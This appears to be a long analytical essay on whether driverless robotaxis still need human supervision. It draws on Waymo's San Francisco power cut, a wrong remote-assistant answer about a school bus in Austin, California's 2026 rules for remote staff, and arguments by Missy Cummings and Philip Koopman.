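| Requests per mile | Falls if the car becomes bolder rather than more capable | Cruise, in 2023; none of Markey's seven companies |
| Share of requests in which the answer changed what the car did | Depends on how readily the car asks | None of the seven |
| Share of answers that were wrong | Depends on who checks them | None of the seven |
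| Stops of two minutes or more per mile | Includes some ordinary traffic delays | Filed with California's utilities regulator; Waymo claims confidentiality |
| Immobilised cars per mile | Leaves out cars that remote advice gets moving | Filed with the California DMV since 2026 |

The most useful measures would be requests for human help per mile and wrong decisions per mile, taken together. A company can reduce requests by letting the car proceed on weaker evidence, much as it can reduce needless braking by raising the detection threshold. If both rates fell, the cars would be getting better at driving without help.

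### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

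The cars coped for the first five hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started returning cars to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for human help rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. KQED and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both mistakenly describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays, and more than 96% of all stops ended when the car drove on by itself. KQED reports that Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two.

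A simple model of a queue shows how replies can slow down so suddenly. If requests arrive at a rate λ, and *c* agents each answer μ requests a minute, then once λ exceeds *c*μ, the number waiting after *t* minutes is

$$B = (\lambda - c\mu)\,t$$

and a new request waits about *B*/(*c*μ) minutes. In an invented example, 20 agents take 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 60 a minute.

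| Requests per minute | Waiting after half an hour | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Hardly any | A few seconds at most |
| 66 | 180 | 3 minutes |
| 80 | 600 | 10 minutes |
| 120 | 1,800 | 30 minutes |

When requests double from 40 to 80 a minute, the delay grows from seconds to ten minutes. A company that staffs for average demand therefore risks long delays whenever an event makes hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once.

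Still, the size of the backlog is a little surprising. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had required an answer, and all had happened in one hour, agents would have received about 120 requests a minute. Seventy agents taking 20 seconds per request could answer 210 a minute. Perhaps only some of the agents had the right certification, or each answer took longer, or waiting cars repeated their requests. Agents were also helping cars in other cities. Without knowing which of these mattered most, outsiders can't tell whether hiring more agents would prevent another backlog.

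Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free the cars in a particular order. That is difficult if staff handle each car as a separate request.

The city had trouble reaching Waymo as well. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The agency counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks many more went unreported because its staff were busy.

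There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during another emergency without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text Waymo before it dealt with the problem.

The cars usually detected that the lights were out in December, so perception doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Their confidence was too low to proceed without human confirmation, and too few people were free to give it. Waymo has since set up alerts for surges in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them. This should help in the next power cut, but it relies on someone knowing what kind of emergency it is. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should now demand proof that the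 cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage the phone networks that carry the requests.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The agents' answers came too late in San Francisco. The NTSB's preliminary report on the Austin case found that on 12 January 2026 an agent answered in time but gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped in clear daylight to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

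The NTSB has not published what the agent could see. Three cars passed between the Waymo and the bus and might have briefly hidden the stop arms. An agent who glanced at the video between flashes might have thought the lights were off. Or the agent may simply have made a mistake.

Markey's office suggests that the agent may have lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images over a slow connection, but neither explanation seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents without US licences are in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter because the bus stood still throughout.

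The office more usefully asks why the car followed unsafe advice when every company says its software would reject such advice. Software can reject a suggested path if the car's sensors detect a cyclist there. But this car's software had requested the agent's input because it could not resolve something with confidence, and nothing was physically blocking the car's way, so the software had little basis for overruling the answer.

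Even accurate agents could cause many violations under this arrangement. For example, if cars stopped correctly for 1,000 school buses with active signals and asked about every one, agents who were right 99% of the time would cause ten cars to drive on illegally. Waymo could require two agents to answer "No" before the car moves. If their errors were independent, that would reduce the ten violations to 0.1, but both agents would be looking at the same video, so the improvement would be smaller. A car could also wait until the bus put its stop arms away, though it would sometimes end up waiting behind a parked bus with faulty lights.

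It isn't clear how many of the other school bus incidents involved a wrong answer from an agent. The NTSB is also examining one from 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March. The software fault that led to Waymo's school bus recall explains some of the earlier incidents, but correcting it would not stop an agent from giving a wrong answer.

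### How quickly and accurately do people respond?

A safety driver has to notice mistakes that the software may not detect. The driver in Tempe was looking down for a third of the trip, and experiments suggest that even attentive people need time to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that people took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels about 48 metres in that time. Many of these studies used simulators and gave people a signal to take over, so they provide little evidence of how long a driver needs to spot an error without a signal.

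People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If this applies to safety drivers, they will miss a larger share of the software's errors as it improves and makes fewer of them.

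Remote assistants have an advantage here, because they know from a request that something needs attention. But if nearly every school bus they're asked about is parked with its lights off, they could come to expect the answer to be "No". This is only a possible explanation for the mistake in Austin, because Waymo hasn't published how often each answer is correct.

Waymo reviews a sample of its agents' answers and decertifies agents who make mistakes until they have been retrained. Tesla audits requests at random. None of the letters gives an error rate. The companies could measure one by occasionally giving agents a recorded scene with a known answer without telling them, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage. Using the Austin scene this way could show whether most people would make the same mistake as the agent did.

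Shift lengths for the staff who help driverless vehicles vary by company. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, agents work shifts of less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. They advise trucks rather than drive them, but fatigue can affect how they judge an unusual scene, just as it affects steering.

### What California requires of remote staff

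California's April 2026 rules set standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. A company must tell the DMV who its assistants are, and train and certify them for their tasks. Assistants must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. They need a valid driving licence, but according to the California State Assembly, the DMV has confirmed that it can be a foreign one. Waymo can therefore continue to use agents in the Philippines.

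The rules for remote drivers are stricter. They must be licensed for the type of vehicle they are driving, and must have held a licence for three years with no penalty points for negligent driving. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit, although the state limits the hours of ordinary taxi drivers.

Other provisions address problems like those San Francisco had during the power cut. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with someone who knows the car's situation. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message, according to the California DMV.

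The Assembly's summary lists no minimum number of assistants per car and no deadline for answering a car's own request. Under these rules, the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone in December should have reached someone within 30 seconds, but the cars at the dark intersections could still have waited as long as they did for an answer.

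## Will human supervision remain necessary?

Driverless services still employ people to help the cars, and some engineers argue that they always will. Whether people remain necessary depends on whether their job is to watch every car, answer when a car requests help, or oversee the whole fleet and decide where it may drive. Waymo's record is good evidence that cars can drive on city streets without a person watching each one. Cars still seem to need people to answer their requests, though that could change. The need for people to oversee fleets has the strongest support.

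### The argument for keeping people involved

The argument's best-known proponent is Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise NHTSA on safety. Pieced together from her papers and articles, it runs like this:

1. Rare hazards never run out, so a driverless car will keep meeting situations that its training did not cover.
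2. Software that learns from examples can't reason reliably about unfamiliar scenes, and can't reliably detect when its own output is wrong.
3. The resulting errors can kill people.
4. Therefore, a person must stay involved.

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, bases the second premise on a distinction from cognitive science. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from what the senses or sensors pick up, while top-down reasoning uses expectations to fill in what is missing. A driver who sees a lane marking disappear under snow can work out where it continues without having studied thousands of snowy roads.

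Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping in lane involves the least, followed by stopping at a stop sign, recognising a stop sign half covered by leaves, and making sense of contradictory signs. She argues that machine learning handles the least uncertain tasks well but can't handle the most uncertain, and that such systems "should not be operating in safety critical systems without significant human oversight". She added in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that these models can't assess whether their own estimates are good enough.

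It is less clear how long she expects this to last. In the 2021 paper, she writes that real breakthroughs will have to wait for a method that can reason about context and causes, which somebody might still invent. But on the podcast The Deep View in December 2024, she said that companies are "never going to solve" cars' difficulty in representing the world correctly. The 2021 claim is easier to defend because nobody can rule out a better method.

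Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, similarly writes that companies won't remove people completely this decade, and probably not in the next, without a major innovation. His main reason is the long tail of rare hazards. He doesn't consider human help a failure. In his view, companies are competing to reduce it enough to make a profit without causing a catastrophe.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. It also requires that a person would catch enough of the errors and that no other remedy would work as well. The best objections concern these two unstated assumptions.

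### Hazards can become rarer without running out

Driverless cars will probably keep encountering unfamiliar hazards, since new vehicles, road layouts and local customs keep appearing. But human supervision can stop being worthwhile long before that ends.

Suppose one person earns $20 an hour watching five cars that average 15 miles an hour. If the cars would otherwise seriously injure someone every million miles, and the watcher prevents every injury, preventing each one takes about 13,000 hours and costs about $270,000. If the cars would injure someone only once in 100 million miles, the cost rises to about $27 million. A city could probably prevent more injuries by spending that money on safer crossings.

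These numbers are invented, but they show why the rate of harm matters more than whether new hazards still exist. Koopman accepts this when he says companies need to catch only enough edge cases for people to tolerate the rest.

### Can software detect that it is out of its depth?

Cummings supports the second premise with a Cruise crash from June 2022. The Cruise car was turning left in front of an oncoming Prius when it braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection. Its software had predicted that the Prius would turn, which was physically impossible at the Prius's speed. The Prius hit the Cruise car, and people in both cars were injured.

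A human driver would have ruled out that turn without thinking about it. But engineers can program a limit on how sharply a car can turn at a given speed, so this crash is better evidence of a bad prediction model than of a permanent limit on software. Some examples in her 2021 paper have a similar weakness, because a car with a good map already has a record of the stop sign behind the leaves and the lane under the snow.

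The freeway closures described earlier are better evidence for Cummings's view. Waymo's cars kept driving into closed lanes after the company had changed its software and restrictions three times. The map showed the lanes as open, so the cars had to infer from cones, signs and lights that the usual layout no longer applied, which is close to what Cummings means by top-down reasoning.

Researchers are trying to build alarms that warn when a learned driving system should not continue, but examples to train them on are difficult to obtain. *CUSP* (2026), a study of off-road driving, points out that earlier systems learned from the moments when a person took over. By then, the person had noticed the hazard and decided to act. If that took a second, an alarm trained on those moments would learn to sound a second late.

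*CUSP* uses a cumulative-sum rule, a standard statistical method for detecting a change from a series of weak signals. If $x_t$ is the estimated danger at moment *t* and *k* is the level considered normal, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and the alarm sounds when the total reaches a set limit. Suppose *k* is 0.3, the limit is 1, and the software makes ten estimates a second. Five estimates of 0.5 in a row would trigger the alarm after half a second, even though an alarm that required a single estimate of 0.8 would stay silent. This helps when the software assigns some danger to a strange scene. It doesn't help if the software confidently rates the scene as safe.

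Remote assistants can help only after a car requests it. Imagine that a fleet meets 100 situations its software can't handle. In 90 of them, the software detects the problem, stops the car and requests help. In the other ten, it drives on. Hiring twice as many assistants would shorten the wait in some of the 90 cases but wouldn't help in the other ten. Koopman observes that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car didn't detect that it needed to ask for help.

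If learned software can't detect its own errors, keeping people on call is a poor remedy, because the software wouldn't alert them when it made one. Someone would have to watch the car continuously, which people do badly.

### Will newer models change this?

Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, might interpret strange scenes better than software trained mainly on driving. Koopman expects them to handle more rare situations, but he doesn't expect them alone to make cars acceptably safe any time soon. He cites no test results to support this, and the published scores discussed earlier come from tests in which the car never drives its planned path, so it is still unclear how much these models will improve safety.

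In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings objects that a language model can give different answers to the same question. Much of that variation comes from a random choice among likely words, which engineers can turn off. The model would then answer much more consistently, but it might repeat the same wrong answer. Her stronger point is that people in transport, medicine and defence underestimate how often these models are wrong.

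Robotaxi companies could test a new model on scenes that have already led cars to request help, comparing its answers with those of the remote agents and with what turned out to be correct. If the model made fewer mistakes than the agents, the case for keeping agents on call would be weaker. The test would also need to include scenes in which the car should have requested help but didn't.

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman expects companies to eventually use chatbots for these requests because chatbots are cheap. He considers this dangerous, since nobody may be accountable for a wrong answer. That risk is a good reason to require testing the chatbots first, but it isn't evidence that a person would answer better.

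### Is it enough to stop?

A driverless car may not need to understand a strange scene if it can stop safely. A person can brake for a heap in the road without knowing what it is, and so can a car that detects that the space is occupied. This reply to the second premise is strong on slow streets but weaker on fast roads, where a stopped car is itself a hazard.

A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about 104 metres from 65 miles an hour. A robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane just past a bend, even to avoid a crash, could easily be hit from behind.

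Stopping can be the wrong choice at low speed too. Cummings describes a 2017 collision in Las Vegas between a driverless shuttle and a lorry that was slowly reversing. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have, but it couldn't.

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. According to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), the car had stopped sideways in the road while attempting a U-turn. A police officer got in and drove it out of the way. Waymo said the incident lasted less than three minutes, and the police said it had no serious consequences. But an officer may not always be free to move a car.

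A car also can't rely on remote help to choose where to stop, because it may lose its connection. Cummings mentions a traffic jam involving 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre. Military drones that lose contact can fly to a safe area by themselves. The equivalent for a robotaxi would be to continue to a quiet side street, but it would still have to interpret the road around it.

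The software first has to detect that it should stop. Koopman notes that cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into freshly poured concrete. Stopping is therefore a good substitute for understanding the hazard if the car detects the problem early and has somewhere safe to wait. Otherwise, the car needs better judgement, or someone has to come and move it.

### Can people catch what the software misses?

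In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the people who monitor automated industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on those same people to notice when the automation fails. The operators have little to do most of the time, so their attention drifts and their skills fade. When they have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than before.

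Wandering attention is a serious problem for any argument that a person should watch the car. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for harm caused by people working with AI, traces research on the problem back to the 1940s. It argues that organisations should therefore plan for lapses in attention and shouldn't let an inattentive operator take all the blame.

Cummings has found evidence of the same weakness. In her team's four-hour driving simulation, people's brain activity fell on average after about 20 minutes, even when they were doing the driving. She concludes that a car that relies on its driver to intervene must be able to check whether the driver is paying attention.

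Attentive monitors can also defer too much to the machine. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes people accepting an automated system's decisions even when these clearly contradict common sense. They appear to supervise but have stopped using their own judgement.

A hypothetical example shows how much a human monitor might still contribute as software improves. Its miss rates come from the visual search experiment described earlier, in which people missed more targets when targets were rare.

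| | Earlier software | Later software |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | One every 100 miles | One every 10,000 miles |
| Share the monitor misses | 7% | 30% |
| Errors nobody catches | One every 1,400 miles | One every 33,000 miles |
| Reduction in errors due to the monitor | 93% | 70% |

The monitored car becomes about 23 times safer even though the monitor is less alert, so Bainbridge's paradox is no reason to hold back better software. But the monitor now prevents one error every 14,000 miles, compared with nearly one every 100 miles before. If the monitor also caused an error every 10,000 miles by intervening wrongly, the later software would be safer without a monitor.

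Human supervisors sometimes introduce errors. Koopman reports that in January 2024, a remote worker's wrong command sent a Waymo car through a red light in San Francisco. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported.

Drivers also need time to take over. Koopman thinks ten seconds may be enough on an empty, straight road, but that someone called into an emergency might need 45 seconds or a minute. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in 45 seconds. He suggests that an occasional driver may be able to help reliably only after the software has brought the car under control.

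### Is being safer than a human driver enough?

The third premise is true, but it applies to human drivers too. Cummings told The Deep View that she isn't asking for perfection, only for cars "slightly better than your average human driver". By that standard, whether the software needs supervision depends on how often the cars hurt people, not on whether it can make a fatal error.

Cummings has also denied that the cars meet her standard. In Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, an undated podcast transcript, she calls it "undeniable that they're not safer than human drivers". The crash rates discussed earlier now contradict her for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets. She wrote in her 2023 article that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but the insurers' study found a lower rate for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. She may still be right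 about other companies, and there is too little data on deaths to settle the question even for Waymo.

Some people object to comparing driverless cars with human drivers. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays their argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that some patients would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both sides compelling. The objection is a good reason to investigate each crash and hold the company responsible for it. But drug regulators weigh lives saved against lives lost, and keeping a safer car off the road also causes deaths.

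Comparing robotaxis with human drivers doesn't show whether supervision is necessary, because a robotaxi could be much safer than a human driver and safer still with supervision. Answering that question would require comparing the same cars with and without supervision. Waymo's crash record can't provide that comparison, since its cars had remote assistance throughout.

### What companies say about removing people

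Robotaxi companies that say they have removed the human usually mean the one in the car. On 24 November 2026, Nuro and Uber announced that they had begun testing in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat. According to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), employees will ride first, and the public launch should follow in early 2027. A year earlier, Nuro had reported a disengagement every 646 miles. Its software may have improved greatly since then, but California no longer publishes the figures that would help outsiders check.

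Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis were driving "with no safety monitor in the car". Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* cites an Electrek report that people appeared to be watching each robotaxi from a car following it. If so, Musk's statement was accurate, but Tesla was still supervising the robotaxis from other cars.

Waymo describes its remote agents as advisers to a car that remains in charge of its own driving. When an interviewer asked Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, whether he could foresee removing remote oversight, he answered "Why?", according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*. The presence of remote staff doesn't prove that they are necessary, because a company may keep people on call even if its cars hardly ever need them, just as lifts still have an emergency button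 decades after they lost their operators.

Cummings suspects that the companies hide how often staff intervene because the numbers would show how far they are from true autonomy. That may be right, but staffing figures alone can't show it. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* draws the opposite conclusion, that Waymo's cars must be handling the vast majority of situations by themselves because there are only 70 agents for 3,000 cars. That conclusion is sound if it means that nobody is driving the cars remotely, but the ratio doesn't show how the cars would manage if the agents stopped answering.

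### Must someone watch every car?

Research led by Coventry University found that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles (Rogerson, 2025, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*). By the earlier estimate, about 1,600 Waymo cars were driving at any moment in February 2026, so monitoring them all would have taken at least 320 people at a time. Waymo had about 70 people on duty, and they were answering requests. Waymo therefore achieved its low rate of injury crashes without anyone continuously watching its cars.

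This is strong evidence that Waymo's software doesn't need a person watching every car on city streets. The evidence doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo now tests with specialists at the wheel, or companies that haven't published comparable data. A new system may need a safety driver for years before its maker has enough evidence to go without one.

The claim that driverless cars need human supervision would be refuted for a given type of road if unsupervised cars did as well as supervised ones running the same software, over enough miles to measure serious injuries. Waymo's results come close to showing this on city streets, although they compare its cars with human drivers rather than with supervised cars. The claim would become plausible again if investigators found a series of deaths that an attentive supervisor could have prevented.

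### Must someone be reachable when a car requests help?

Human supervision remains necessary for now. During San Francisco's power cut, cars blocked streets while they waited for replies, and crews had to retrieve some of them. People also have their clearest advantage in giving this kind of help. Koopman told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", which he considers machine learning's weakest point. The car has usually stopped by the time a person helps, so the person has time to think.

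Driverless cars' need for remote human help could shrink to almost nothing. A company could test whether cars still need it by randomly delaying agents' replies to low-risk requests and recording how often the car found a safe solution by itself. If the replies almost never changed what the cars did, the agents would be adding little. The claim that cars need this help would be refuted if a fleet of thousands ran for a year without it and had no more crashes, illegal manoeuvres or stranded cars than before.

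A drop in requests for human help would not be enough to show that supervision is unnecessary, since a car can also make fewer requests by taking more risks. Koopman warns that pressure to reduce requests encourages such risk-taking.

### Must people oversee the fleet?

Fleet oversight has the strongest case because it covers errors that the cars don't detect. A car that drives into a closed lane without detecting the closure doesn't request help. Police officers, passengers and school officials notice such errors, and engineers and regulators can then work out whether other cars will repeat them. In November 2026, people at Waymo and the California DMV took the cars off freeways after the software failed to keep them out of roadworks.

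Some failures also involve the whole fleet and have little to do with how any one car drives. Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman called Waymo's trouble during the power cut an "operational management failure", since the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He and Cummings both think operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to a Reuters analysis of the power cut. In a 2017 interview with GE, Cummings predicted that "super-dispatchers" would supervise fleets remotely and send out teams when something broke.

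Fleet oversight avoids much of Bainbridge's problem because staff can look for patterns across thousands of trips instead of watching one uneventful drive for a mistake. But they often act only after the first error has happened. Waymo corrected its school bus fault across the fleet about eight weeks after the first event it later traced to that fault. If a fault killed people the first time it appeared, fleet oversight could only prevent further deaths.

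Evidence against the need for fleet oversight is harder to define. A fleet's software would have to identify new kinds of failure and restrict the fleet's operation before any person noticed them. It would have to do so for several years in several cities, while human reviewers checked its decisions and found nothing to change.

Even then, people might want someone to answer for the fleet. Koopman points out that a car can't be legally responsible for anything, and he would hold the manufacturer accountable when its software drives negligently. That is a choice about who should bear responsibility, so no crash rate, however low, could prove that accountability is unnecessary.
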